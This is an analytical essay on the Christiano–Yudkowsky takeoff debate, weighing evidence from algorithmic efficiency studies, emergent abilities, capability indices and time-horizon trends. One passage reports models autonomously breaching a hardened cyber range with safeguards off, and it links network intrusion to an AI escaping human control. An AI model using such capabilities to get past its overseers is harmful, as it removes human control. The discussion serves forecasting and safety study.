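Christiano said it would surprise him if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on training compute. He meant on established tasks that many people were already trying to improve, and he expected the largest gains to shrink as each field grew. An idea counts as an innovation here if finding it takes little work compared with all the earlier work on the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a hundred start-ups spent $10 billion between them and one of them, spending $100 million, found an idea worth a tenfold saving. Christiano said it would. He also agreed that it would be significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, its sister laboratory, by a factor of ten on translation within a year.

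Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's. He thought many ideas of that kind remained to be found, but was less sure that anyone was being paid to look for them. A few years without such a gain would therefore be only weak evidence against his view, while a single one would be clearer evidence against Christiano's.

Christiano at first didn't count the transformer as a counterexample to his view, because he thought its effect was modest. Earlier translation programs had combined attention, a technique that lets a model draw on any part of a passage, with an older kind of network called an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. He thought the transformer mostly kept the attention and removed the LSTM. But the results in the original 2017 paper seemed to show that it needed about a hundred times less training compute for English to German and ten times less for English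 to French. A small team had found this improvement on a task that Google already cared about. Christiano admitted he was surprised but kept his prediction for the future, and Yudkowsky suggested checking whether such surprising figures were right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed which kind of result would be most convincing. Suppose an old method needed 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score. If a new method reaches that score with 100 units, it has cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, and both numbers come from real training runs. If the new method uses 1,000 units and gets a much better score, someone has to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. Christiano pointed out that methods developed at one scale usually work badly far beyond it, because nobody has made the necessary adjustments. The estimate will therefore tend to overstate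 the new method's savings. Both thought that matching old performance with a tenth of the compute was more impressive, but Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish such comparisons for expensive models.

### What the transformer was worth

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods have the same effect as steadily increasing a model's size and data. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (plausible range five to fourteen), so efficiency nearly tripled each year. They estimated that the transformer made compute use 7.2 times as efficient (range 3.3 to 46), which is nearly two years of progress at the field's usual pace.

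Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, so it can't show whether the improvement came in many steps or a few. When they allowed the rate to change once, they found a pronounced difference between the rates before and after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and little difference around other dates. But they had few results from before 2017 and didn't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

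Training models directly gives better evidence about individual ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced one improvement at a time in small transformers. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, raised it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of them must have overlapped.

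They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of about 77. The same idea can therefore look like a moderate improvement or a huge one, depending on which error target is used.

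This happens when two methods have scaling laws with different slopes. Suppose the error above the floor falls as *C*^(−*b*₁) for the LSTM and *C*^(−*b*₂) for the transformer, with *b*₂ larger. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, the LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(*b*₂/*b*₁), so the transformer's advantage grows as *C*^(*b*₂/*b*₁ − 1). Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year if compute increases 4.1-fold a year. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.2.

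They estimate the following breakdown for a training run of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares are on a logarithmic scale so that they can be added.

| Source of the gain | Compute saved, compared with an LSTM | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data (2022) | 3.7 times | 16% |
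| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The gain in the second row came from correcting a mistake. Developers had been following a 2020 formula that made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, which wasted more compute as budgets grew.

Two ideas supplied 88 per cent of the measured gain, which looks much more like Yudkowsky's picture of progress than Christiano's. The transformer's estimated advantage was already about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, so much of its gain was available early. But the advantage kept growing as companies spent more, and that later growth changes the slope of progress instead of causing a jump. Yudkowsky had foreseen this, telling Christiano that a big win might work only slightly better when first demonstrated and be worth four or ten times the compute a couple of years later. He suspected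 that this would matter to Christiano's view but not to his own.

Christiano had also said that a single idea that turned a method that wasn't scaling into one that was would surprise him more than any particular number. The LSTMs in these experiments don't fit that description, because they did keep improving with compute, only more slowly. But a method that needs hundreds of times more compute than its rival would be impractical even if it kept improving.

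The 2023 figures rest on a long extrapolation. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho objects that the experiments used at most about 1/100,000 of the compute of the models they are supposed to describe. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the experiments suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in slopes a quarter larger or smaller, the two large ideas still supplied most of the gain.

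### The gains since the transformer

Progress within the transformer era looks more like Christiano's description. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of model recipe and text collection, using one published recipe and one public collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Six years of better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better text over the same period made it 12 times as efficient.

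At this scale, everything open developers had learned about model design in six years produced slightly less than the fourfold gain Christiano said would surprise him if it came from one idea. The gains from data were larger but apparently gradual. Developers moved from web pages that Reddit users had recommended to filtered copies of much of the internet, and eventually trained separate programs to predict which text would help. The gains from data and from recipes were also mostly independent, so neither depended on a lucky combination of the two.

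These experiments probably understate how much the design changes helped. Many of these changes keep training stable or let it run across thousands of chips, which hardly matters for a tiny model. The experiments may overstate the benefit of data filtering, because a large model can cope better with poor text. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, meaning text generated by other AI models.

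In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from published results. He thinks improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer itself, have raised efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He checks this against a small program that now matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $73 instead of about $43,000. He attributes this 600-fold saving roughly to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), better use of the chips (2.5) and better data (8). Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and these factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. But they show how several moderate improvements can multiply into a saving large enough to look like a breakthrough.

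People inside the companies may know of larger ideas. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has seen many results that outsiders haven't, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading developer regularly finds efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and occasionally about 10 times. About thirteen gains of 1.2 times equal one of 10 times, so even rare large ideas could supply much of the total. But he doesn't name the tenfold ideas or the tasks they helped with, and Byrnes suspects that some of the gains he has in mind came from better hardware or better data.

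Even whether methods seem to be improving depends on which older method they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues describe a company that trains the same improved transformer every year with a growing budget. Its methods seem to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but stay exactly twice as efficient when measured against an ordinary transformer. Settling the factor-of-four question therefore requires choosing the older method beforehand, and the fairest choice is the best one in use when the new idea appeared.

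### Reasoning models

The best candidate for a large new idea since 2021 is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers make one by training an ordinary language model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that few truly algorithmic changes have had a massive impact in recent years, and names this kind of training as the main one.

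Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from reasoning models as a multiple of training compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating the test scores of OpenAI's ordinary models to their training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, then divided this by the compute used for GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's starting point. The gain was about 9 times on a set of very difficult science questions and on the order of 10 times on two sets of competition mathematics problems. A similar comparison between two of Anthropic's models gave gains between 1 and 100 times, again with a central estimate of about 10. The version allowed to reason longest gained four times as much on harder mathematics as on science.

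Gains were much smaller elsewhere. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one in which a model guesses the location shown in a photograph. Reasoning also barely helped on a creative writing test. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check the answers. AI tests contain many such problems, so an average over tests probably overstates the benefit to ordinary work.

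Taken at face value, a tenfold gain on established tests is more than twice what Christiano said would surprise him. OpenAI's size doesn't make the gain less of a problem for his view. He accepted that a tenfold win by DeepMind would count against his view at a time when DeepMind was also a large laboratory, but small compared with everyone else working on the problem combined.

However, this result is less clean than the kind Christiano and Yudkowsky preferred. Ho and Berg had to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach a new level, and there may not be enough text for such a training run. Part of the gain comes from using more compute each time the model runs. Anthropic's reasoning model wrote 10 to 20 times as much when it was allowed to think at length, and the extra thinking accounted for about half the improvement. If the new training and the extra thinking contributed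 equal factors to a tenfold gain, each factor would be about 3.2. The new training alone might then fall just short of a fourfold gain, but the estimate is far too rough to be sure.

The way the method spread fits Yudkowsky's view better. Christiano had doubted that anyone could scale up a new idea tenfold straight away. Yet in January 2025 Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on this kind of training instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions. The method was still cheap relative to what companies could afford, so they had plenty of room to scale it up.

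This didn't produce a sudden takeoff. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the yearly rate of improvement on one broad index of AI ability nearly doubled at around the same time. Evidently, a large idea can arrive in a crowded field and change the rate of progress without causing an enormous jump.

### How many years is a tenfold gain worth?

AI's methods already improve quickly. If efficiency normally triples every year, it rises ninefold in two years, so an idea that raises it tenfold equals only a little over two years of normal progress. In general, the number of years is log(gain) / log(yearly factor), which here is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1.

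The answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency usually improves, which nobody knows well. In early 2026 Epoch AI published Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. That estimate includes improvements in data and in the training that follows the initial stage. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, based on the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of ability. Patel and Han's experiments, which combine better recipes with better text, give a factor of only 1.57 at small scale.

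| Usual yearly gain in efficiency | Fourfold idea | Tenfold idea | Hundredfold idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han) | 3.1 years | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 4 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

These figures don't include rising budgets. If compute grows about fourfold a year while efficiency triples, total progress is about twelvefold a year, and an idea that gives a tenfold gain puts the field only eleven months ahead.

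In the table, only a hundredfold idea at the slowest pace equals ten years of progress, the size at which jumps start to be rare in technology. The factor-of-four test is therefore quite strict for Christiano, because he could lose it several times without AI ever making a jump that is unusual in the history of technology. For the same reason, a win for Yudkowsky would be good evidence that large ideas remain but only weak evidence that one of them will cause a sudden takeoff.

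### DeepSeek: a leap by a small group?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American ones. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1, and the share price of the chip company Nvidia fell by about 17 per cent. *DeepSeek v3*, a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reports that training V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. Meta had used eleven times as many hours to train Llama 3.1, its largest open model. If a small company could really cut chip time by a factor of eleven, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's view.

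Much of that gap comes from choosing Llama for the comparison. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, while Llama uses all of them. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Llama needed about ten times as much calculation as V3 for each piece of text it learned from. But Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that also uses all its parts, needed only about 1.6 times as much as V3. Mixture-of-experts designs were known before 2021, and Christiano had said their benefit was too small to trouble him.

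Amodei argues that V3 was on trend. He compares it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three or four times cheaper by then. He also judges V3 to be about two times worse than Sonnet, so it could have cost up to eight times less and still been on trend.

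Amodei was writing about a competitor, in an essay in favour of restricting chip exports to China, and the fourfold trend is his own guess. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 was about 5.4 times cheaper. If V3 was as much worse than Sonnet as he says, a trend of only twofold a year would still explain a roughly fourfold saving. DeepSeek also wasn't very small. Amodei cites reports that it had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, and guesses that the main American companies had only two or three times as many. The $5.6 million covered V3's training run but not the research that led to it.

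R1 comes closer to the clean test, because it matched an existing model, o1, with apparently much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's at perhaps 4 × 10²⁵, roughly ten times as many. But the figure for o1 is speculative, and the saving came from several improvements at once. DeepSeek also already knew that reasoning models worked, which made its task much easier.

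Small groups have enough compute to find useful methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett, lists the compute behind methods used in V3 and Llama 3. The figure for FlashAttention, which speeds up training by using a chip's memory better, is about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly one six-thousandth of the estimate for R1. But the largest ideas have mostly come from large companies. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had far more compute than most rivals. This supports Christiano's doubt that a small newcomer would overtake a well-funded industry, but it doesn't support his expectation that individual gains would be small.

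### More than added layers?

Yudkowsky also predicted in 2021 that stacking more layers onto existing designs wouldn't be enough to reach general AI. Such a system might contain many stacked layers, he said, but it would need other ideas as well. He thought matching it with a GPT-like design would take far more than ten times the compute, if it was possible at all. Christiano didn't think he disagreed, because he expected ordinary progress to have led to a different design by the time general AI arrived. They differed over whether the new ideas would be big insights or an accumulation of small ones.

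The leading companies publish little about the designs of their newest models, so the best evidence comes from open ones. In early 2025 Amodei wrote that all current models used the basic transformer. A year later Epoch AI published Ho's comparison of GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3. He noted that V3 uses a mixture of experts, a different form of attention and a different way of recording word order, but he thought the two didn't look that different as algorithms. Training has changed the most, and now uses carefully chosen text, examples written by other models and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

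Yudkowsky was therefore right that developers would do more than add layers, but so far they haven't had to depart from the old design as much as his forecast suggested. If reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as one of the one to four big insights he expected, it came from an industry already spending billions, and competitors copied it within months. If it doesn't count, language models have improved greatly since 2021 without any of those insights. But his forecast was about general intelligence, so he can still say that a decisive idea is missing.

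The result most favourable to Yudkowsky is in mathematics. Christiano had said it would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view if adding layers stopped helping and a clever idea then produced remarkable results. On one set of competition problems, Epoch AI found that ordinary models were improving fairly slowly, while reasoning models did far better. But ordinary models were still improving, so this is a milder version of what Christiano described.

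Byrnes thinks that once people know what they are trying to build, they quickly get close to the most efficient way of building it, an idea he loosely associates with Christiano. He takes the small gains since the transformer as support for this. But he concludes that if the idea also holds for a completely new kind of AI, that AI might need little improvement between its first success and its full power, which would make a sudden takeoff more likely. The transformer is a poor precedent for such speed, because developers took until 2022 to correct the balance between model size and training data, and their training text was still improving in 2025.

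## Do measured AI capabilities rise steadily or in jumps?

Efficiency figures show how much compute a new method saves a developer. Christiano and Yudkowsky cared more about what the resulting systems could do, and whether those capabilities appear to rise steadily or in jumps depends in large part on how they are measured.

### One improvement, three charts

If the earlier job, which any single mistake ruins, had 100 steps instead of twenty, a system that gets each step right with probability *r* would complete it with probability *r*^100. The same system would complete a job of ln(0.5)/ln(*r*) steps half the time.

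| Reliability of each step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Steps it completes half the time | Chance of completing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 90% |

Each row has a tenth of the mistakes of the row above and about ten times the task length, so both columns are straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Someone who needs the whole task done sees a system that almost never works, then one that works about a third of the time, then one worth relying on. How fast this happens depends on how fast the mistake rate falls. If it halves every year, starting from one step in ten, success reaches 8 per cent after two years, 28 per cent after three and 53 per cent after four. If it halves every four months, the same rise takes sixteen months.

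Anyone who tracked the mistakes could have predicted the last column, but they would also have needed to know how many steps the task has and what kind of mistakes the system makes. A system that notices and repairs its errors will succeed earlier than the formula implies. A system that can't get past one obstacle will fail every time, however reliable it is at everything else.

### Emergent abilities

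Language models seemed to provide real examples of this in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did about as well as chance and larger ones did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's arithmetic, for example, stayed close to zero through several sizes of model and then rose sharply.

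Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these leaps came from how the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed cases appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong characters, it improved gradually with model size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

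This is good evidence that something improves before the leap. The leap still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and people usually pay for the right answer. Christiano wants to judge progress by measures people care about, and those often give no partial credit.

Later research on whether such leaps can be predicted has had mixed results. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their general prediction error falls below a certain level. This happened even with scoring rules that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every case. But models of different sizes began to improve at about the same error, so forecasters can track that error for signs of a coming leap.

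In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast the point at which performance on a task takes off. They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the pattern to predict when it would appear without the extra training. In some cases they could predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is about a year's warning. The method also requires somebody to have chosen the task and written a test for it.

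Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Chance also affects whether a model acquires a skill. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. Some acquired a skill while others of the same size didn't, and the share that acquired it changed gradually with size. A developer who can afford only one large training run would therefore see a jump even if the average over many runs changed gradually.

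### Many sudden skills can make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) suggests how sudden skills and smooth scaling laws can coexist. It treats a model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. In this account, training teaches the most frequently useful skills first. If the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)), then the error that remains after *n* skills is proportional to *n*^(−α), which is a smooth power law like the ones researchers observe.

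If α = 1, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so the thousandth skill removes only about a thousandth of it. Nobody would notice that on a chart of average error, but a user who needed that skill would see the model go from failing to succeeding.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with many subtasks, some of which came up more often than others. A small network learned each subtask abruptly while its average error fell smoothly. In real language models, they found groups of predictions that seem to rely on a common skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Some predictions improved suddenly during training, but others improved gradually, perhaps because they draw on several skills at once. The theory is therefore plausible for language models but much less well established than for the artificial problem.

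Christiano can point out that, under the quantization model, no single skill affects the total error much. But the total weights skills by how often they come up in text, and a rare skill, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, can have large consequences. If the model is right, the error curve would be smooth whether or not the next skill learned is dangerous, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks.

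### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Any single test eventually becomes too easy to be useful. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test measures progress only in a narrow range if its questions are about equally hard, and that varying their difficulty widely extends the range but makes the results noisier. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining 41 tests. When the same models have taken two tests, their scores show which test is harder, and a chain of such comparisons places old and new models on one scale.

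The index assumes that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. A model with capability *c* should score 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))) on a test of difficulty *d*, where *a* is how steeply scores rise. If *d* is 150 and *a* is 0.2, a model at 140 scores 12 per cent, one at 150 scores 50 per cent and one at 160 scores 88 per cent. When capability rises steadily on the index, scores on each test therefore rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

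Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It recalculates all the scores as new results arrive, so a model's score can change. For instance, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but by November 2026 it had 169.

The straightness of the trend also depends partly on the assumed curve. *General capability* argues that no measure of ability has a natural unit and that the index's intervals come from its modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. Stretching the scale could bend a straight line, but it couldn't hide an abrupt jump or change the length of a six-month lead. Another objection is that a single number averages over very different abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four skills instead of one, partly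 because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI.

### A bend in 2024 and a record in 2026

The best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, according to a line Epoch AI fitted to the thirteen models that set a record in that period. All thirteen scored within about two points of the line, which is roughly two months of progress.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend | Ahead of trend, to the nearest half month |
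|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 1.5 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 (forecast) | 5 months |

Before reasoning models arrived, measured capabilities rose by about 6 points a year. One Epoch AI estimate, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates a near-doubling of the pace to April 2024. That was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so reasoning models may not be the whole cause. The method looks for a single break, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

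Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data from each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. It uses unusual machine-learning problems and gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three consist largely of mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may not extend to other tasks.

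Epoch AI therefore found both a jump and a change of slope. In September 2024 the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the older one, which equals about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. That is far less than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for in the history of technology. The change of slope mattered much more. Extending the older line to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, but the actual record was 174, a difference of more than four years of progress at the old rate.

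Christiano can fairly claim that frontier progress stayed close to a straight line for two years while spending rose enormously. Yudkowsky can reply that a forecaster in early 2024 also had a straight line to extrapolate, and that within months it no longer gave good forecasts.

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 beat the previous record by 5 points, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months of progress. The score was about 6 points above the trend, at the upper edge of the 90 per cent prediction range for the next record implied by Epoch AI's September data. This comparison is rough because recalculation had raised some scores since September. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record by 17 November, so the gain was not limited to one company for long. One or two results can't show whether the trend has steepened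 again.

The value of a 5-point gain depends on the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged Fable 5.2 no better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but well worth using on long or very difficult tasks.

### METR's time horizons

METR uses a measure of ability that is easier to picture, the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, have AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating an AI's success rate to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the AI's success rate is 50 per cent. It is the real-world counterpart of the third column in the reliability table.

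Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024 and early 2025. METR's revised set of tasks, published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of just over four months since 2023. Epoch AI found a break in this series too, in October 2024, when progress sped up by about 40 per cent, enough to shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

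The two measures agree well. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should therefore double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figure. The measures aren't fully independent, since both depend heavily on programming, but their tests and methods differ.

In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. By April 2026, according to the website Globaia, METR's estimate had reached about 17 hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to 4 hours over those fourteen months, while doubling every four months, the more recent trend, would have brought it to about 11. METR treats readings above 16 hours as less reliable because it has few tasks that long, so the difference between 11 and 17 shouldn't count for much. The shortage of long tasks is also making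 the clearest smooth trend in the debate hard to measure as systems become more powerful.

### A network that no model could break, then one that two always did

Some measures of what AI can accomplish have jumped. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened defences, and the institute had not planted any way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never compromised the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without help in every run they completed, and both had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

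The attack was easier than a real one because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The result shows that these models can defeat strong static defences, but not how they would perform against people watching for them.

Scores on general measures rose only slightly between the failing model and the first successful one. Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the index and GPT-6 Astra at 166, a gap of about three and a half months of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 65.7 to 72.6 per cent on a test of everyday computer use.

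Compounding reliability can't easily explain a change this large. Four index points correspond to about four-fifths of a doubling in time horizon. Suppose the attack was so long that GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded one time in sixteen. If mistakes are independent, a system whose horizon is longer by that amount should succeed about one time in five, nowhere near every time. Either hacking ability rose much faster than general ability, or the network contained an obstacle that one model could never overcome and its successor always could. In the second case, the many successful runs count as only one piece of evidence, because they all depend on the same obstacle.

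This is the best recent example of what Yudkowsky describes. A modest increase in general ability took a system from never succeeding to always succeeding, and breaking into networks is one of the skills an AI would need to escape human control. Christiano can answer that there was warning. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network, and a harder one was the obvious next step. People who followed hacking tests could have expected a model to beat that one eventually. But nobody appears to have predicted from the general index that this model would do it, and the index can't be used to make that prediction.

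### From 2.5 to 41 per cent of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as design and animation work. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

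This apparent leap fits smooth progress quite well. The best score on the Epoch index was about 150 in October 2025 and 174 in November 2026. An S-shaped curve that passes through 2.5 per cent on the freelance projects at 150 and 41.3 per cent at 174 implies 26 per cent at 169, GPT-6 Astra's index score. The real figure was a little lower, so the last step was slightly steeper than the curve. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Opus 5.5 level with GPT-6 Astra on the index in October, and the two models also did equally well on the freelance projects.

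Christiano can therefore claim this as a case in which steady gains in ability produced a fast but continuous rise in useful work. However, he couldn't have drawn the curve in advance, because in October 2025 there was only one usable point, close to zero, and nothing to show how steep the curve would be. Without knowing the steepness, even a perfect forecast of the index would have left almost the whole range of success rates possible. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model at 138.8 on the index scored 8 per cent and one at 142.0 scored 19 per cent, according to data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. If freelance success had risen that steeply, a gain of 24 index points would have taken it from 2.5 to about 98 per cent. If it had risen half as steeply as it actually did, it would have reached 12 per cent.

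Progress in games also looks fast. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. The index normally gains about 7 points in that time.

AI models still fall short of harder standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Although the leading models earned most of the marks, a count of the employees they could replace would still be zero. If that count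 rises quickly next year, it will look like a jump to anyone who wasn't following the marks.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics had the largest jump by this report's measure, years of progress at the earlier average rate. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Those six months therefore brought more than 34 years of progress at the earlier rate.

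The solutions came one after another, though, rather than from a single advance, so the count looks more like an extreme change of slope than a jump. It is hard to tell from a fixed list whether the change will last. At the recent pace, the other 68 problems would be solved in little more than a year, unless they are much harder.

The way the list was compiled helps explain the suddenness. It contains only problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so a system slightly weaker than the best mathematicians would score almost nothing on it. If many of the problems are only somewhat beyond human reach, a steadily improving AI will solve them close together in time. At the usual rate, an AI would take about thirteen months to cross a cluster 15 points wide on the index scale. The solutions also don't seem to come from one narrow trick. djbinder examined whether AI is mainly good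 at finding counterexamples, and found that these made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

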